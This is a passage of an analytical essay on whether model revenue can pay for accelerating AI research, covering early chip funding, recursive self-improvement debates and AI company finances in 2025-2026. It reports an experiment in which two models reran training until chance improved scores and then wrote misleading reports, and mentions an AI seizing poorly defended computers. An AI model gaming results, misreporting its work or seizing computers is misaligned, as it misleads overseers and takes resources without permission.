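Governments can pay for a technology years before consumers want it. In 1958 and 1959, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, which combines several electronic components on one chip. The companies largely funded the work themselves. The first chips cost much more than the separate parts they replaced, so makers of ordinary electronics had little reason to buy them. The designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft wanted them anyway, because they needed small, light and reliable computers.

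The economist John Tilton published figures for American chip sales in his 1971 book *International Diffusion of Technology*.

| Year | Average price of a chip | Total sales | Share for defense and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% |

The government's early purchases gave chip makers practice, which lowered their costs until other customers could afford chips. By 1968 those customers were spending almost $200 million a year. The government was spending about $115 million, far more than in 1962, though its share of the market had fallen.

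This money for research still came from sales, but the case shows that the buyer need not be a consumer or behave like one. An agency with a launch date cannot wait for next year's chip, so Dhebar's problem of customers who hold off for a better version hardly arises. The agency may also pay $50 for something that saves weight on a rocket.

Governments could probably support a much larger AI industry than this. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.7 percent of American GDP in 1966, and investors were putting 2 percent into AI in early 2026. The United States has spent a far larger share than either in wartime. Erdil and Besiroglu expect military competition to weaken restrictions on AI, and it could also lead governments to fund AI.

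NASA's budget was already falling before the first Moon landing in 1969, but chip makers could cope because private demand had grown by then. Government purchases supported the chip through its first few years. Paying for ever-faster progress indefinitely would require much more.

### Using AI to build better AI

A developer can also shorten the loop without selling anything by having copies of each AI system write code and run experiments for the next one. If every system is better at research than the last, this could become an intelligence explosion.

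This possibility was central to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson compared his imaginary company UberTool, which keeps its improvements to itself, with a real project led by Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. But it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

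Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a developer that stops selling loses both revenue and the customers who find faults and discover new uses.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse makes an engineer slightly faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI that improves its own design would be improving the thing that does the research. Yudkowsky also said he would be highly skeptical of an UberTool that talked about future cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

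J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, took a position closer to Hanson's in *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute essay. Max More had said that a superintelligence would need plenty of money, and Hall explained how an AI would earn it. An AI needs power, space, communications and equipment like any other business, so it can reinvest no more than its profit margin. Hall assumed a margin of 10 percent, which was still a thousand times the share of its resources that he thought American society devoted to improving AI.

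Hall estimated that 30,000 Americans worked on AI and related sciences, and assumed that together they improved AI at the pace of Moore's law. One AI with the ability of one researcher would then add only about 0.002 percent a year to its own intelligence. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. Even if it got better at making chips, Intel would too, and buying from Intel would remain cheaper. Hall calculated that the AI would still gain more from trade even if it reinvested everything it had and 300 researchers could do the work of the 30,000.

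Hall then imagined that all 30,000 researchers resigned in favor of AI copies and donated their salaries to rent computers. As computers got cheaper and software improved, the number of researchers the same budget could support would a little more than triple every year, reaching the equivalent of 5 billion after ten years. He considered this an upper limit.

In that scenario, the research can accelerate without a bigger budget, so sales don't have to grow. But this works only if computers keep getting cheaper. Chip makers have paid for the work that makes them cheaper with revenue from other customers.

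Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might instead seize poorly defended computers on the internet. Hall thought it unlikely that an AI using stolen computers could devote more than 10 percent of them to research.

Hall's argument is convincing for a single AI competing with the rest of the world, but less so for a company that runs thousands of copies and keeps their best ideas secret, because it could not buy those ideas from anyone else. Hall also argued that if programming were easy for AI, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. They have such assistants now, and The Decoder reports that Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Even so, Anthropic has behaved much as Hall predicted, selling Claude's work to customers and buying its computing from other companies.

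### AI's share of AI research in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni 2026) gives the figure for March as 1 percent. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Hall's scenario also has 30,000 AIs, but each of them could replace a scientist.

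Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of these figures, presents them as a way for the public to follow how much of the work AI does. The share of work Claude leads doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people take just as long on the rest, the next model may not arrive much sooner.

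METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence on speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the method of analysis, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

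Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has sped up but attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after counting the extra computing for experiments separately. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive will want to buy more computing.

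This matters for the funding objection because computing for experiments costs money. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's use of its own AI has sped up its research partly by giving the company a reason to spend more.

An experiment by Epoch AI shows how far AI was from doing the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a method for improving a trained AI system. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

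Sol achieved at most 35 percent of the human method's gain, and only 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still did not match it.

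The test covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The result is also compatible with METR's finding. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments even if people still supply the important ideas. But people limit the pace as long as they have to check the results. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

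### Chips, power and lost sales

A developer that uses its own AI can save on salaries, but it still has to pay for chips and electricity. Suppose a company releases one model a year and spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing for each. If AI takes over all the researchers' work at no extra cost, the company saves 20 percent per model. If each model also takes six months instead of a year and needs as much computing as before, the company can develop models faster without selling anything, but its total spending rises from $5 billion to $8 billion a year.

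Actual computing bills are larger and have risen faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 2026 figure includes computing for serving customers as well as for research.

A chip that is running an AI researcher cannot serve a paying customer at the same time, so when computing is scarce, a developer gives up revenue to use its own technology. Hall described this choice. A developer that expects its research to pay off soon will accept the loss, but it then needs investors or savings to cover its costs.

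The need for money would stop growing if AI could keep improving on the same computers. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

research speed ∝ labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

With a fixed amount of computing, doubling the research labor makes research about 46 percent faster. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability also doubles the research labor its copies can supply on the same chips. If each doubling took 14.5 percent more work than the last, as it did for computer chips under Moore's law, it would take only 78 percent as long as the last (1.145 ÷ 1.46). If the first doubling took a year, even an infinite series of them would take less than five years in total. At $4 billion a year for computing, the whole acceleration would cost less than $20 billion, which investors could pay even if there were no sales.

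But if each doubling took more than 46 percent more work than the last, the intervals would get longer. Nobody knows how much more work each doubling takes in AI, and the formula is unlikely to hold when labor grows enormously but the number of experiments stays the same. If it fails, the developer has to buy more chips to keep accelerating.

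## AI companies: whether each model pays for the next

The companies developing the most advanced AI models are a good test of the funding objection. They spend billions of dollars on each model, and a better one usually appears within months, from a rival or from the same company. Because each model sells for such a short time, a company can recover its cost only by earning a very large margin on it each month.

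### What GPT-5 earned in four months

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and GPT-5.2 on December 11. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated whether GPT-5 had earned back its development cost by then. They wrote the analysis for Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI.

OpenAI does not publish accounts for single models, so the revenue estimate covers everything the company sold in those four months, including access to older models. Monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December, which gives roughly $6 billion for the period. The cost estimates draw on press reports, company statements and data on staff numbers and pay.

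| GPT-5's time as the main model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users, paying and free | $4 billion |
| Margin | $2 billion |
| Staff (except research), marketing and administration | almost $2 billion |
| Research in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

At about $0.5 billion a month, the margin would have taken ten months to cover the cost of the research. Even if it had kept growing as fast as OpenAI's revenue, which was tripling every year, it would have taken about eight months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

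Sevilla and colleagues are 90 percent confident that the margin was between 25 and 45 percent of revenue. Their January estimate, reported in Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, was about 50 percent, or $2.9 billion, which is still well short of $5 billion. They lowered it in March after learning that serving users had cost more than they thought.

The research cost is harder to estimate. The $5 billion figure covers only what OpenAI spent after it released its previous major model, o3, in April 2025. It leaves out earlier work on reasoning that GPT-5 probably relied on, but it includes spending on ideas that will help later models. If three-fifths of the $5 billion went to those ideas, GPT-5 roughly broke even.

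Treating GPT-5.2 as part of the same product doesn't change the result much. It brought in about $2 billion of margin in its first three months, but OpenAI probably spent at least another $2 billion to develop it. The combined totals are $4 billion of margin and more than $7 billion of research spending.

Using figures for a whole year avoids having to divide research spending between models. In 2025 OpenAI had a margin of about $4.3 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, and it spent about $15 billion on research. Customers therefore paid for less than 30 percent of the research, even before OpenAI paid for marketing and the staff who ran its products, and investors paid for the rest.

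### Amodei's account of profitable models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a company can make losses like these every year even if each of its models is profitable. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example he gave to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In The Decoder's summary of the same example, the company also spends $1 billion on the next model in 2024, so it loses $800 million that year.

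In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes the cost of serving customers. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves a margin of $3 billion, while the company is spending $10 billion on the next model.

A little algebra separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Let *C* be the cost of developing the present model, *m* the margin it earns per dollar of that cost, and *k* the number of times more expensive the next model is. In the year when the company sells one model and trains the next,

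yearly result = *mC* − *kC* = (*m* − *k*) × *C*

A model recovers its own cost if *m* is at least 1, but it pays for the next model only if *m* is at least *k*. In Amodei's example, *m* is 3 and *k* is 10, so the model is very profitable but covers only 30 percent of its successor's cost. For GPT-5, Epoch's figures give an *m* of about 0.4.

The table continues the example until the cost of a new model stops rising.

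| Year | Margin from the model on sale | Spending on the next model | Result for the year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1bn | −$1bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $3bn | $10bn | −$7bn | −$8bn |
| 3 | $30bn | $100bn | −$70bn | −$78bn |
| 4 | $300bn | $100bn | +$200bn | +$122bn |

Investors have to put in $78 billion before the company has a profitable year, although every model earns three times its cost. They depend almost entirely on the last model to get their money back. If it brought in only $75 billion, the company would end up $3 billion short even if it then stopped training new models.

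The sales period affects *m*. If the $3 billion would arrive evenly over a year, but a better model takes away the customers after four months, the older model earns $1 billion and only just recovers its cost.

Patel objected that a company has to keep training new models, because if it stopped, it would make a profit for a couple of months and then lose its customers to better ones. Amodei replied that the cost of training has to level off eventually. The industry's computing was growing about threefold a year, while he thought AI might make the economy grow by 10 or 20 percent a year. Once each model costs about as much as the last, *k* is close to 1, and any model that earns back its own cost can also pay for the next one.

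This is a reasonable answer for an investor, but it partly supports the funding objection, because the profits arrive when research spending stops growing so fast. Progress need not slow down then. Amodei expects better algorithms to keep improving the models, and AI that does more of the research could produce more progress from a steady budget. But if progress depends on each model costing several times as much as the last, Amodei's account implies that the acceleration will end.

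### Computers ordered before the customers arrive

Amodei also described how sales and research compete for the same computers. A company has to order computing long before it knows how much customers will want. In his example, it pays $100 billion for a year of computing and expects to use half of it to serve customers, bringing in $150 billion. The other rows of the table keep the same ratio of revenue to computing used for customers, but assume weaker or stronger demand.

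| What customers pay | Computing used for customers | Computing left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75bn | $25bn | $75bn | −$25bn |
| $150bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| $225bn | $75bn | $25bn | $125bn |

For a year or so, weak sales therefore leave more computing for research, the opposite of what the objection predicts. This effect ends when the company has to buy more computing. Amodei said that companies without revenue could not raise money or buy computing for the following year. According to Fortune (2026), he said in the interview that Anthropic was spending more cautiously than some others because even a slight miscalculation could ruin it. He told Patel that a company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for an enormous leap in demand and the leap came a year late.

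### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the main figures.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6bn | $17.5bn |
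| Operating profit or loss | +$974m | −$567m |

Operating expenses include research, so customers paid for about 97 percent of what Anthropic spent on running the business and developing new models in the third quarter. That is a much larger share than OpenAI's customers covered in 2025. Anthropic is also ahead of its own plan, since it had told investors that it would break even in 2028, according to an earlier Fortune article.

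Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on computing it bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts the cost of this computing at $5 billion. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Amodei's rule is that companies make losses when they overestimate demand. They can also make losses when they underestimate it, because strong sales can leave them short of computing and they overpay to get more quickly. That is probably why the computing was so expensive here.

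Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing its convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the company must record a loss but pays out no cash.

The accounts do not show whether any one model recovered its cost. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, points out that nobody can calculate the margin from the computing bill, because the bill includes more than the cost of serving customers.

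The $17 billion came from customers rather than investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by the time of its first filing in October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had needed little of the investors' money. Sacra reports that the company's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using a net $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

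Anthropic sold more shares in November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the total as 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion. Some of these belonged to existing shareholders. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company itself was selling roughly 956 million. Anthropic therefore raised about $79 billion before fees, more than customers would pay in a year at the third-quarter rate. The share price rose 17 percent on the first day, but that gain went to the buyers and gave Anthropic no extra money for research.

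Anthropic is raising so much because it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further payments that the total leaves out. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take about 13 years to bring in $895 billion of revenue.

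Only about $70 billion of it falls due within a year. Anthropic could cover that three times over with the $147 billion it had available in September and the proceeds of the share sale. Later payments depend on sales it has not yet made. Revenue from customers has nearly covered the cost of Anthropic's research so far, and investors are betting that customers will also pay for research on a much larger scale.

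### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI depends far more on its investors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's target. Annualized revenue usually means sales over a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year, but OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure.

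The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Even if customers had paid at November's rate all year, investors' money would have covered almost half of its spending.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17bn | About $10bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6bn | $13.5bn |
| Latest money from investors | About $79bn | About $11bn of the $20bn it wanted |

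The OpenAI column combines several reports. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's and that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by November 6, after cutting its goal from $30 billion to $20 billion. The operating loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

The gap in revenue is partly due to bookkeeping. When a customer spends a dollar on a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The gap in losses is harder to explain this way because both methods give the same profit.

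Some of the money invested in AI companies also returns to the investors as sales. capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and supplies its computing. An investor that gets much of its money back as sales may keep investing for longer than one that only hopes for a profit.

The stagnation looks at first like an example of the funding objection. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, and the company's revenue grew by about 50 percent from the second quarter to the third. It released GPT-6.2 two months later, and customer spending stopped growing. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9 percent of API spending, which is what software developers pay to use models in their own programs, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage.

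But customers seem to have rejected this model because of its faults, not because it came too soon. Several early testers disliked it, and one recommended a rival from Anthropic for coding. Google released a popular model in late November. If GPT-6.2 had been much better than GPT-6, customers might have spent more on it, as they had on GPT-6. OpenAI's revenue also held steady after a disappointing launch, whereas a computer maker with an unpopular new model could have lost most of its sales.

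OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, and 虎嗅网 reports that it expects to use $40 billion of it in 2027. At that rate, the money would last about three years. But OpenAI has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present revenue.

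### Cheaper open-weight models

A model stops earning a high margin when customers can get something almost as good for much less. The alternative is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of the computing needed to run it.

Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December 2026, and Forlini writes that it was well received in its first few days.

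Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on what its failures cost to fix. Suppose an open model completes 65 percent of a company's programming tasks at $1 per attempt, a leading closed model completes 85 percent at $10, and a programmer has to fix every failed task. If a fix costs $20, the average task costs $8 with the open model and $13 with the closed one. If a fix costs $100, the average task costs $36 with the open model and $25 with the closed one. The two models cost the same when a fix costs $45. Companies would therefore use the open model for work in which mistakes are cheap to correct and the closed model for the rest, at least until open models complete as many tasks.

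Competitors may soon match a new model at a much lower price. Dubach notes in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that the open model Qwen 3.5-35B matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests while costing 10 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, compared with $3 for Claude. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls fiftyfold in a year. At that rate, after a four-month period like GPT-5's, the same performance would cost about a quarter as much.

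This limits the margin as well as the sales period. Patel told Amodei that a company's margin depends on how good the alternative is, as the price of a drug does in Acemoglu and Linn's model. If the best models stopped improving, the open ones would catch up and the margin would disappear. An AI company therefore has a strong reason to keep paying for research even when its last model has not recovered its cost.

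So far, the pressure on prices has not prevented high margins. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that computing cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of data-center capacity, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million in revenue per megawatt. At that revenue, the margin on the computers that serve customers would be at least 70 percent. By contrast, he said OpenAI lost money on every sale when it ran GPT-4 on older chips. The high margins are best cases, but they suggest that margins improved a good deal after GPT-5.

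According to Anthropic's accounts, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use must have added about $6 billion, roughly ten times that loss.

### Data-center chips that lose value

The computers that run the models become obsolete too. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, releases a new generation about once a year, and each does more work for the same money. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* compares the H100 with the newer GB200. An H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and a GB200 for $4.30, but the GB200 can do about five times as much work, so processing the same amount of input text costs about three times as much on the H100.

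Owners disagree with some investors about how fast such chips lose value. Companies spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it, often five or six. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years would be more realistic and that technology companies were overstating their profits. Nvidia replied that customers were still heavily using chips it had released in 2020. Spreading the price of a $30,000 chip over three years instead of six raises its annual cost from $5,000 to $10,000.

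Both sides could be right, because a chip can remain useful long after it has lost most of its value. To match the GB200 on cost, the owner of an H100 would have to rent it out for about 86 cents an hour instead of $2.50. That rate would probably still cover the electricity, so the owner would keep the chip running, but earning back the purchase price would take almost three times as long.

Owners can charge more than this while computing is scarce. Anthropic's bill for short-term computing suggests that it was scarce in the summer of 2026, which supports the longer estimates for now. But the scarcity comes from AI companies' own growth, so if their sales disappointed, old chips would lose value just when the companies could least afford the loss.

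New chips also help fund research because they make models cheaper to run, which raises the margin. An AI company that rents its computers by the month gets this benefit, while the owner of the old chips bears the loss on them. A company with contracts lasting many years may have to keep paying for chips that its rivals have replaced. Anthropic has taken on more of this risk through its commitments in exchange for cheaper computing today.

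### Revenue that outlasts a model

OpenAI earns money from the work behind GPT-5 for longer than the four months GPT-5 was its main model. Most ChatGPT subscribers who paid for GPT-5 in November kept paying in December and got GPT-5.2. OpenAI says it now has 100 million paying users, according to 虎嗅网. Like people who rent a machine, subscribers and businesses that pay per use have little reason to wait for the next model, so Dhebar's problem hardly affects AI models.

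Paying by use also lets a business switch to a better model the same day, whereas a business that has bought a computer has already spent its money. Revenue therefore rises quickly for the company with the best model and falls just as quickly when a rival overtakes it. Businesses that have built their software around one model will find it harder to switch, and many also sign contracts.

PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, estimated in June 2026 that businesses made up about 80 percent of Anthropic's sales. By September, more than 11,900 customers were paying over $100,000 a year. 财经网 reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook had guessed between 140 and 170 percent.

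This is some of the best evidence against the funding objection. Anthropic replaced its models several times in that year, and the customers who had paid for the old ones spent far more on the new ones. This doesn't show that their spending will keep growing. Many were probably trying the technology on a small scale a year earlier, and a company can give AI to all of its programmers only once. Businesses also pay for AI out of what they earn from their own customers, so they would buy less if automation left those customers without wages.

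Older models can stay on sale after a better one is released. FutureSearch had predicted that AI companies' margins would stay above 50 percent through 2025. It found that the average did, but only because customers moved toward cheaper, older models and business contracts. Margins on the newest models were thinner. A model may therefore earn less than its makers hoped while it is the best available, then make up some of the difference later.

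Research carries over in a similar way. Companies reuse data, software and training methods, much as Volkswagen used the same engines in many cars. If half of the $5 billion OpenAI spent before GPT-5 had lasting value, GPT-5 needed to recover only $2.5 billion, and it came fairly close. Counting research this way doesn't improve the company's overall finances, though, because OpenAI still had to find the full $15 billion in 2025, whichever models the money helped to create.

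### Results that would count for or against the objection

The most useful comparison in future accounts will be between a company's margin on all its models and its research spending. If companies release better models at ever shorter intervals for several years, and their margins cover growing research budgets, the funding objection will be wrong about AI. Anthropic came close to this in mid-2026, but two quarters are too few to show a trend, and $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year.

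The opposite result would be a company delaying a better model it could build because the last one did not sell for long enough. OpenAI is the most likely company to do this. If its revenue stays near $50 billion through several more releases that customers like, and it then cuts research as its cash runs down, every step of the objection will have occurred at one company. If the customers and money go to Anthropic or Google instead, AI research may continue at the same pace, as chip research did when most chip makers stopped building the most advanced factories.

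The split of computing between research and customers is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, suggested watching whether research gets a smaller share, because companies would put research ahead of customers if a little more computing could greatly speed up progress. A falling share could therefore mean that research is yielding less than it did. But in Amodei's example, the share also falls when sales are better than expected, and the company may be spending more on research than ever. Only a fall in total research spending would support the objection.

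Share prices are an even poorer guide. Nvidia's fell 8 percent on December 4, 2026, the day after the *Journal*'s report on OpenAI, but investors were also reacting to a Senate hearing at which Jensen Huang had testified. A crash could cut off money for research even if every model had recovered its cost. The companies' accounts would support the objection only if they showed that margins had fallen behind research costs before investors left, and that this happened because sales periods had shortened.
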